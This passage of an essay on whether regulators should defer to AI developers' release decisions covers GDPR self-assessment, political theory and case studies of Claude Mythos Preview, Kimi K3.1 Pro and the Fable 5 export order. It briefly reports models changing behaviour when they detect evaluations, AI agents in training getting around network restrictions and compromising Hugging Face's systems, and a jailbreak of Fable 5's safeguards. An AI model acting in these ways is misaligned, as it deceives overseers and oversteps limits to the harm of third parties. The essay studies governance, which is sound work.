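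The regulation defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to process the data. A bank that scores loan applicants is a controller. If it hires a cloud company to run the scoring, the cloud company is a processor and follows the bank's instructions. Article 35 requires the bank to assess its own plan, so the controller, which Katyal treats as a judge, is one of the parties.

Article 35 requires the controller to take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" to seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. Article 36 requires the controller to consult a public authority, but only if the controller's own assessment shows a high risk that its safeguards would not reduce. The authority then normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can use its other powers, including a ban. A bank that rates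 the remaining risk as moderate, whether honestly or for convenience, does not have to consult the authority, though the authority can still investigate on its own initiative.

The GDPR is therefore an example of supervised self-assessment, which is also roughly what AI developers do when they write their own risk reports. Self-assessment has some value because it leaves a document that someone can later compare with events, but it provides much less separation than Katyal wants.

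### What a company has instead of votes

On Ely's theory, legislators earn deference because the people they govern can remove them. Nobody outside an AI company can remove its directors, so a defender of deference has to find something else that ties the company's interests to those of outsiders.

Shareholders seem the closest match to voters, since they can replace directors somewhat as voters replace legislators, but they are also the people who profit. Maryland's voters could have removed their legislators for taxing the Bank of the United States, but had little reason to, because the bank was paying instead of them. Wide access to a product is no substitute either. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, object to companies that call a release democratic because many people can use it. In the 1950s, they recall, parents could buy their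 children a science kit with real uranium in it, but owning one gave a family no say in nuclear policy.

Developers could answer that if a model helped somebody start a pandemic, their own families would be in danger too, so perhaps they represent outsiders virtually, as Maryland's landowners would have represented the bank under a uniform land tax. This argument is fair for the worst disasters but weak for harms developers may not share, such as attacks on rural hospitals. Even for disasters it is incomplete, because everyone may share the risk equally but not the gains. Suppose a release gives everybody a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying and makes a senior employee $20 million richer. The employee may think the risk worth taking, but someone in Nairobi who gets nothing has no reason to agree.

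Expertise is a reason to trust a developer's predictions, but expert and well-meaning organisations can miss harms that local people would have noticed. After the Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Some critics blame the higher pay in AIDS work, which drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people affected had little chance to influence the foundation. AI developers may also know their products less well than their test results suggest, because recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

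Competition mainly protects customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. A hospital that never dealt with the developer can't do that, and competition may even make matters worse for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

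Liability is the best of the substitutes because it makes the company bear third parties' losses. In the earlier example, a release gained the company $100 million and its customers $200 million but cost third parties $400 million. If the company had to pay for that loss, it would lose $300 million overall, so it would withhold the model or make it safer. If the loss were only $250 million, the company could raise its prices enough to compensate the third parties in full, and it would release the model.

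The case for deference depends on the company actually having to pay. If victims recover a quarter of the $400 million, the company breaks even, and if they recover a tenth, it makes $60 million. Victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used, or that he needed it. A large enough loss could bankrupt the company and leave most claims unpaid, and no payment can undo a death. A regulator has a good reason to defer where victims can prove their losses and the company can pay, but attacks with AI models often won't meet those conditions.

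### Everyone is affected by something

If regulators withheld deference whenever the people affected by a company's decision had no vote on it, they would have to review almost every private decision. A supermarket that closes a branch harms neighbours who had no part in the choice, and so does a factory that moves abroad.

Some political theorists come close to accepting this because they start from the all-affected principle, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray introduce the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, but others get worse storms and, having no vote in Texas, send spies and eventually soldiers. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model could similarly expose foreigners to harm from a decision in which they had no say.

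Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the principle, taken seriously, gives virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Nobody can list the people a decision will actually affect before making it, because the list depends on which option wins, so everyone whom any option might affect would need a vote. Somebody also has to choose the options, and almost anything could be among them. Goodin recognised that this is impossible, and that people's private lives and the internal running of businesses need some protection. As a substitute, he suggested that international law could require compensation for affected people. In a later chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, he adds that the principle determines who should vote on a matter, but another principle has to determine which matters should go to a vote.

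Nozick's example of the rejected suitors illustrates the same difficulty, and Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, extends his point from individuals to organisations. In 2016 Harvard turned away 35,315 applicants. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so with a vote on admissions they could have admitted themselves. Stilz thinks the choice belongs to Harvard alone, though justice forbids it to reject people for their race, religion or sex. *Defining the demos* similarly proposes to restrict what a group may do to others instead of giving everyone affected a vote.

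Some of the apparent freedom in these examples comes from public rules. Carens, in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), points out that when Nozick wrote in the early 1970s, the law did not allow the woman to marry another woman. She made her own choice from options that legislators had already limited. AI companies also depend on public choices, such as the rules on whose writing they may use for training and who pays when a stranger misuses the product. A company that relies on those rules can't treat its release decision as purely private.

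The suitor, the Harvard applicant and a rival company that loses customers all miss something they hoped to get, while the hospital loses records it already had and was entitled to keep. This distinction seems to be what matters, but it depends on a view about what people are entitled to. No fair procedure can supply that view by itself, so Tribe's objection to Ely applies to companies as well.

Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle, as a "tripwire" that gives a reason to investigate. Excluding affected people from a decision should carry about that much weight. If a release may harm people who had no say in it, a regulator should look more closely, but may still decide not to intervene.

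### Can outsiders vote for a law instead?

Defenders of deference have a good reply to much of this. Although a company has no voters, the people it shuts out can vote for politicians who will regulate it, just as people who liked filled milk could vote to bring it back. If Congress leaves release decisions to developers, perhaps most voters are content with that, and under Ely's own theory the choice deserves respect.

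The reply does not work for foreigners. Fung and Gray quote a joke that the political scientist Robert Dahl heard from a friend in Latin America, who wanted his people to vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. The complaint behind the joke is reasonable, even though hardly anyone would accept the proposal. If an American model helps somebody attack a hospital in Peru, the patients can only press their own government for better security or a ban on the product.

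It is also weak for large, scattered groups, for the reasons Ackerman gave. If the $400 million loss falls on four million people, each loses $100, while the company has $100 million at stake and can afford lobbyists. Such groups sometimes win, as clean air and food safety laws show, but a regulator can't count on it.

People also can't campaign about something they don't know exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so Hugging Face could hardly have known to lobby against the tests beforehand. Speed causes a similar problem, because no legislature could have acted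 in the eleven days between the hosted launch of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights.

However, a legislature can pass a general law in advance and leave individual cases to a regulator. The objection is right that regulators should not give themselves powers that elected politicians have withheld. The replies support a law that gives a regulator such powers, and a regulator that uses them more readily on behalf of people with little political influence than on behalf of a company's rivals.

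### The right to object

Outsiders could have some power over a release without having a vote. Political theorists who follow Philip Pettit call the underlying ideal non-domination. In Rost's summary, nobody should have unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and the test is whether those people can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. On this view, a company with such power over outsiders wrongs them even if it always treats them kindly, because their safety depends on its goodwill.

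Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, say that the public can challenge an AI company only if people can organise, the company does not hold all the power, and information is available from independent sources. Hospitals, for example, could form an association, get an outside laboratory's results on how well a model finds security flaws, and take their objection to somebody other than the developer.

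Consultations that companies run themselves seldom meet these conditions. Cohen and Suzor report that laboratories tend to ask the public quick, narrow questions and keep control of the agenda. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, discusses one of the more serious attempts, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans in 2023 to propose principles for an AI model. The participants' principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the much longer document Anthropic published in 2026 does not mention the experiment. The participants proposed how a model should behave, but nobody asked them whether to release one.

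*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues for going much further. At the top of its four-tier scale, citizens jointly own training data and sit in assemblies that oversee deployment. This could work for a city's welfare software, where the people affected are fairly easy to identify, but a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, which raises Goodin's problem again.

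A right to object is sometimes better than a vote. Stilz imagines that factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians want the jobs, 10 million Bolivians will lose any joint election. They may do better before an international commission that must hear them and let them appeal, even without a vote on it. Stilz does not call this arrangement democratic, since a kind monarch could also listen to his subjects, but it may produce the fairer result.

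How much existing arrangements offer is uncertain. Rost rated six, from sentencing software in US courts to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and found that legitimacy and non-domination were weak more consistently than the ability to correct a system or to keep working under stress. However, one person made all the ratings. The most capable models also tended to have the least developed oversight, so it is hard to tell whether capability or poor oversight causes the weakness. Defendants can't inspect the sentencing software or challenge its inputs, but it is simple enough that disclosure and a right to challenge it would solve most of the problem. Disclosure helps less with a model that behaves differently during tests.

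Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They admire the rule at rocket launches that any station can halt the countdown. That rule makes sense for a small group of trained controllers, but if any outsider could halt a release, no company would release anything, including models that help hospitals defend themselves. A more workable arrangement would let outsiders take their objections to an independent body with the power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would be better evidence of whether a company listens than the number of comments it received.

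### Four questions for a regulator

Ely, Ackerman and Komesar each supply part of a test for when a regulator should defer.

The question *"Who bears the harm without a say?"* comes from Ely's account of virtual representation. To answer it, a regulator should check whether the people who control the release, or who can punish those who do, would suffer the same harm as people who have no say in it. Only harm to something people are entitled to keep counts. Otherwise the question would cover anyone disappointed by another person's choice, such as a rejected suitor.

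*Can they protect themselves another way?* Ackerman showed that a group's formal rights are a poor guide to its political power. Four million voters may have less of it than one company with lobbyists. The answer also has to cover protection outside politics, such as lawsuits, insurance and better computer security.

Stone could defer to Congress on the filled milk ban partly because Congress could lift it in any later year. Ely's theory also relies on decisions being reversible, since voters punish legislators only after they act. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over an irreversible AI decision has to come before it takes effect. For example, outsiders who organise after a company has published a model's weights cannot reverse the release.

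The legal scholar Neil Komesar argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that one institution's failures are weak grounds for preferring another, because the other may fail for the same reasons. For example, people who are too scattered to bargain with a polluter are often too scattered to sue it or lobby against it. Similarly, a US regulator may not listen to foreigners any more than a US company does.

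The state may even be the greater threat. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Americans who feared surveillance were better off with Anthropic's decision than with the department's. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that the answer does not depend on one chief executive's courage. His argument implies that "the state" includes several institutions, some more responsive than others.

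The table applies the questions to three imaginary releases.

| | Hosted chatbot that takes a rival's customers | Hosted model that helps criminals attack hospitals | The same model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm without a say? | The rival, which had no right to keep them | Hospitals and patients | Hospitals and patients |
| Can they protect themselves another way? | Yes, with a better product | Partly, through security, lawsuits and lobbying | Less, since misuse is harder to trace |
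| Can anyone undo the decision? | Yes | Future access, but not past attacks | No |
| Would the state hear them better? | It has little reason to | Probably, if they are at home | Probably, if they are at home |
| Reasonable response | Defer | Require a hearing and safeguards | Hold the release until after a hearing |

If no one outside the company suffers serious harm, the regulator need not ask the remaining questions. If someone does, poor protection and a permanent decision each strengthen the case for intervening, but the comparison with the state can still defeat it.

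### Why the process comes first

A bad process is a reason to distrust a decision, but it doesn't show what the right decision would have been. The court in West Virginia could see that the woman had received no proper reasons, and it didn't have to calculate how much care she needed. Similarly, a regulator may find that a developer ignored hospitals without knowing how much they should have counted. The regulator may also understand the model less well than the company does.

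The natural first step is to repair the process. The regulator could make the developer show its test results to the hospitals' representatives, answer their objections in writing and decide again. It could also require the equal treatment that Ely found in the tax cases, so that if the developer gives its largest customers a month's warning to fix their security, it gives hospitals the same month. The developer may then reach its original decision for better reasons, and the regulator can defer to it.

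Sending a decision back does little good after a release that nobody can reverse, so the regulator has to hold such a release until the hearing is over. If the $300 million that the company and its customers gain in the earlier example arrives evenly over a year, a month's delay postpones about $25 million of it. That delay is easy to justify if a $400 million loss is likely but hard to justify if the loss is a remote possibility, so even a regulator that cares mainly about process has to make a rough estimate of the outcome.

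Some decisions are unacceptable no matter how many hearings a developer holds. It might listen to everyone, publish its reasons, and still release a model that readily helps novices make a deadly virus. Under a purely process-based account, the regulator would have no grounds to block the release. It needs something like Stilz's limits of justice, which restrict what a company may do to other people however carefully it decided.

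## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides alone who gets access

A developer can also make a defensible decision after consulting almost no one outside the company. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Instead, it gave the model to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was therefore deciding both whether to hold the model back and whom to protect first. Regulators have good reason to defer to a company that withholds a dangerous model, but much less reason to let it choose whom to protect.

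### About fifty partners

Anthropic gave its reasons in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models before long, perhaps with less care, so defenders had limited time to get ahead.

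Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty others that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement. The partners were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report on the results within 90 days.

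No rule required Anthropic to limit access to the model. In a footnote to the *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's tests, Anthropic said that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which Anthropic judged to remain low. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials and let government bodies test it, but it presented the choice of partners as its own. In April it gave no criteria for that choice beyond the importance of the partners' software.

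News reports often call the model "Mythos", which can be confused with a later model. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) distinguishes Mythos Preview from its successor, Mythos 5, which a US order took offline in June along with Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Who had to wait

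Large American banks got early access. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report of 20 April, lists Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley alongside JPMorgan. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Cost was also a problem for smaller banks, according to CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic would charge $25 for every million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times the price of its best public model. At those prices, a scan that read 400 million tokens and wrote 40 million would cost $15,000. The large banks did pass on some of their findings, so small banks got some warnings second-hand.

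European banks also asked for access. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reported that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. An Anthropic executive promised British banks access within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). But at the start of June, the only body outside the United States known to have the model was the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested it before the launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Some European banks may have received it without a public announcement.

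Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government agency that helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, had to wait for access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had no access, although the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, was already using the model. Anthropic was not necessarily to blame, since it had briefed CISA on the model, and the agency may have been slowed by the loss of more than a third of its staff. CISA got full access in June, but Defense One found that the White House had not yet given it clear instructions for using the model.

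The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest. Anthropic offered it access in late May after lobbying by the EU, and the two then spent months negotiating the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model. American restrictions on foreign users also complicated the talks. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Neither ENISA nor the British institute that had been among the first to test Mythos Preview got the newer Mythos 5.1.

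Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and their code runs inside the products of much richer organisations. They could apply for access, but Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 of their projects and sent them reports of flaws. By its update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which only 75 had been fixed. Its public dashboard, as quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), showed 1,596 reports of all severities to 281 projects on the same day, and 97 known fixes. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

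These maintainers needed time more than access to the model. Divided evenly, Anthropic's $4 million in donations would come to less than $4,000 for each project it scanned. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, but as credits for its own models, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A model can draft a repair, but somebody still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything else.

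On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It said that an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible way to do the most good with a few places, but it favours large organisations. A thousand regional hospitals with 100,000 patients each serve as many people as one company with 100 million customers, but no single hospital comes near that figure. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like these, and the 200 or so partners make up at most one in a thousand of them.

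### Why holding the model back deserves deference

Withholding a model doesn't take away anything third parties already had. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, a hospital that had never dealt with the company gained some months in which fewer attackers had such a tool. Programmers who wanted the model for ordinary work did lose an opportunity, but their complaint is closer to a rejected suitor's than to that of a hospital harmed by an attack. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could have used the model.

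Most of the evidence suggests that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did, although the security expert Bruce Schneier denied this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). The British government wrote in April that its institute's tests had shown the model to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Schneier also found the small number of repairs suspicious, but a likely explanation is that the volunteers responsible for them were overworked. Companies using a weaker public model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

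By June, some early fears seemed overstated, according to Reuters in CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. It is hard to know how much the restriction contributed to the calm. If Anthropic was too cautious, it mainly delayed access for people who wanted the model, whereas too bold a release would have done some permanent damage.

Anthropic could also revise its decision at any time. It expanded access from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks, and it could cut users off. But its control was imperfect. Computerworld, citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorized group had been using the model regularly, apparently not for cybersecurity.

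Time was also short. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A public inquiry into the whole plan could easily have taken longer, leaving the flaws unfixed in the meantime.

It is also not obvious that the US government would have listened to outsiders more. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reported objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that computing power was not a constraint and that talks about adding organisations were continuing. Here the company wanted to give wider access than the government did. The dispute foreshadowed the government's later role in choosing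 developers' customers.

Anthropic also stood to gain from its restraint. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", and the partners were likely to become paying customers. A hospital has little reason to care about these benefits as long as the restriction protects it, but it should worry about relying on a company's goodwill, because the next developer with such a model may see more profit in selling it to everyone. Deferring to Anthropic's decision in April therefore doesn't commit a regulator to deferring to every developer in the same position.

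### Why choosing whom to protect is different

By choosing partners, Anthropic gives some outsiders a head start over others. A defender of the company could answer that the model is its property, so a bank it turns away has no more of a grievance than an applicant rejected by Harvard. This is a fair answer to JPMorgan's rivals if they are complaining about competition, but a less convincing one to those banks' depositors.

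In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. If that forecast was right, how soon an organisation got access to Mythos Preview could determine whether it repaired its software before those other models arrived. Anthropic built one of the tools that made the software's flaws easy to find, though it did not create the flaws.

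Ely's idea of virtual representation helps in judging the list of partners. Mozilla sends the same Firefox repair to every user, so it can hardly protect its American users without also protecting a hospital in Nairobi. JPMorgan's repairs to its own payment system protect JPMorgan and its customers. Anthropic can therefore more easily defend giving early access to makers of widely used software than to a large bank. It moved in this direction in June, when many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

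This protection doesn't extend to outsiders who use software the partners don't use. If six clinics rely on a records system written by a local firm that has since closed, no partner has a reason of its own to look for flaws in it. The clinics also have to install the fixes they do receive, and many small organisations are slow to do so.

Another worry is favouritism. Three of the eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. These companies run a large share of the world's computers, so anyone drawing up such a list would probably have included them anyway. But outsiders could not check whether business ties affected the less obvious choices, because Anthropic published neither its criteria nor a full list of partners in April.

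Schneier's best objection is that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to believe its figures. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Researchers normally wait up to 90 days before publishing one. But a company could publish its reasons for admitting one water utility and refusing another without revealing any flaws.

A government might decide more fairly who gets access, but that depends heavily on which government. The US Treasury was a natural place for small American banks to complain. For foreigners, the US government was a worse judge than Anthropic, since it later restricted their access to Mythos 5. The European Commission had good reason to speak for European hospitals and banks, but it had no evident power to change Anthropic's access list and had to negotiate for access like any other applicant.

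The US government probably had such power in April, at least over foreign users, as its use of export controls in June suggests. It could have left the model off the market and still required Anthropic to publish its criteria, give reasons to the organisations it refused, and let them appeal to someone else.

Anthropic has since adopted part of this on its own. Since October 2026, security teams on its paid plans have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through the *Cyber Verification Program*. The Glasswing partners are moving to the same program. A small bank can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still judges the applications. In its first announcement, the company suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for such work, which comes close to conceding that Anthropic should not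 do it permanently.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Staged release predates Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It published larger and larger versions over the following months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves, and in November OpenAI published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

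thezvi notes that the worry about GPT-2 was a general precaution, whereas Anthropic had found actual flaws in actual software. The order of access also mattered less in 2019, because hardly anyone needed GPT-2 to defend themselves. OpenAI could delay everybody without putting one hospital ahead of another. The Brown graduates' copy is a reminder that a developer can delay a capability for only as long as others cannot reproduce it.

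Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model's hacking skill. Moonshot instead reduced the hacking skill of its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and then released it to everyone. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026, and the weights became public on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

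The reduction was modest. The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test, so about five-sixths of the improvement over that model remained. Leaving material out of training is in some ways more robust than teaching a model to refuse, because a user cannot prompt the model to recall something it never learned. But anyone who has the weights can train the model on the material Moonshot left out.

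Unlike Project Glasswing, open weights let a security team in Nairobi use Kimi K3.1 Pro without applying to anyone, provided it can pay for the hardware or find a company that hosts the model. The team can also keep its data on its own machines, which would have avoided one of the disputes that held up ENISA. No government can switch the model off, whereas foreign users of Mythos 5 lost access through an American decision in which they had no say.

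Attackers get the same guarantee. If researchers discover next spring that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more useful to criminals than the test suggested, Moonshot can publish a warning and a safer successor, but it can't take back the copies. The hospital can only improve its own security and hope that its suppliers do the same. Those Anthropic left out could at least press it to reconsider, as the EU did with partial success.

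Objections to Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore needed to be heard before 4 November. The twelve days after the first release would have been a natural time for a regulator to hold the weights back while outsiders tested the model and hospitals responded to the results. Only the Chinese government was well placed to order that. Other governments could have asked websites in their own countries to block the download, but people could have got the same files elsewhere.

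## The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after limiting a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, to chosen partners. Three days later, the US government forced Fable 5 off the market. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials had a plausible worry about harm to people other than Anthropic and its customers, but they acted through a private letter that gave no evidence, set no criteria for lifting the order and offered no hearing.

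### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

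On Friday 12 June officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said that at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer.

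Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter letting a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including the foreign ones.

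### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle therefore needs a licence just as a customer in Toronto does. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order took effect at once, so the only sure way to exclude foreigners was to block all users. The order also covered the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

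Officials probably knew the order would take Fable 5 offline, since they had spent the day asking Anthropic to pull the model for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they used export controls because that was the tool they had. This seems right. No American law clearly let anyone recall an AI model for being unsafe, but export law let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter, with immediate effect.

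Export rules suited Fable poorly because they deal with goods, designs and code that one party hands to another, and users of Fable, a hosted model, never received its weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies still rely on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

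The department could reply that remote use can transfer some of the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The department could also use Rozenshtein's suggestion that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But that would support a control on dangerous answers, not on every answer to every foreigner.

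Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict users in Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown calls this worldwide reach unprecedented. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion dropped the case once the controls were lifted. No court has ruled on this use of the rule, so the department can try it again.

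### How dangerous was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called it routine defensive work and tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

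Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with it. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and Anthropic also ran the comparison with other models. The government published no tests that could confirm or contradict her assessment or that comparison.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. A government can consider what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, or only what the model can do. Suppose attackers can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a hospital's software with models already on sale. A jailbroken Fable that finds the same 90 adds nothing, while one that finds 99 adds nine. Judging by capability alone would restrict the model in both cases, along with most other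 frontier models.

Hoefer's best argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This is more persuasive for open-weight models than for Fable, because Anthropic could switch Fable off as soon as better evidence appeared. However, switching it off would not undo an attack that had already happened.

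The public evidence favours Anthropic on this flaw, but there were other reasons to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those skills from anyone with a subscription. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past the safeguards, the risks might justify the kind of intervention that governments make with other technologies. Somebody found a small flaw within two days of the launch, so it was fair to ask whether there were bigger ones.

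### The company's testing

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the final month, and deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests. At the launch, it warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks and, eventually, probably a universal one.

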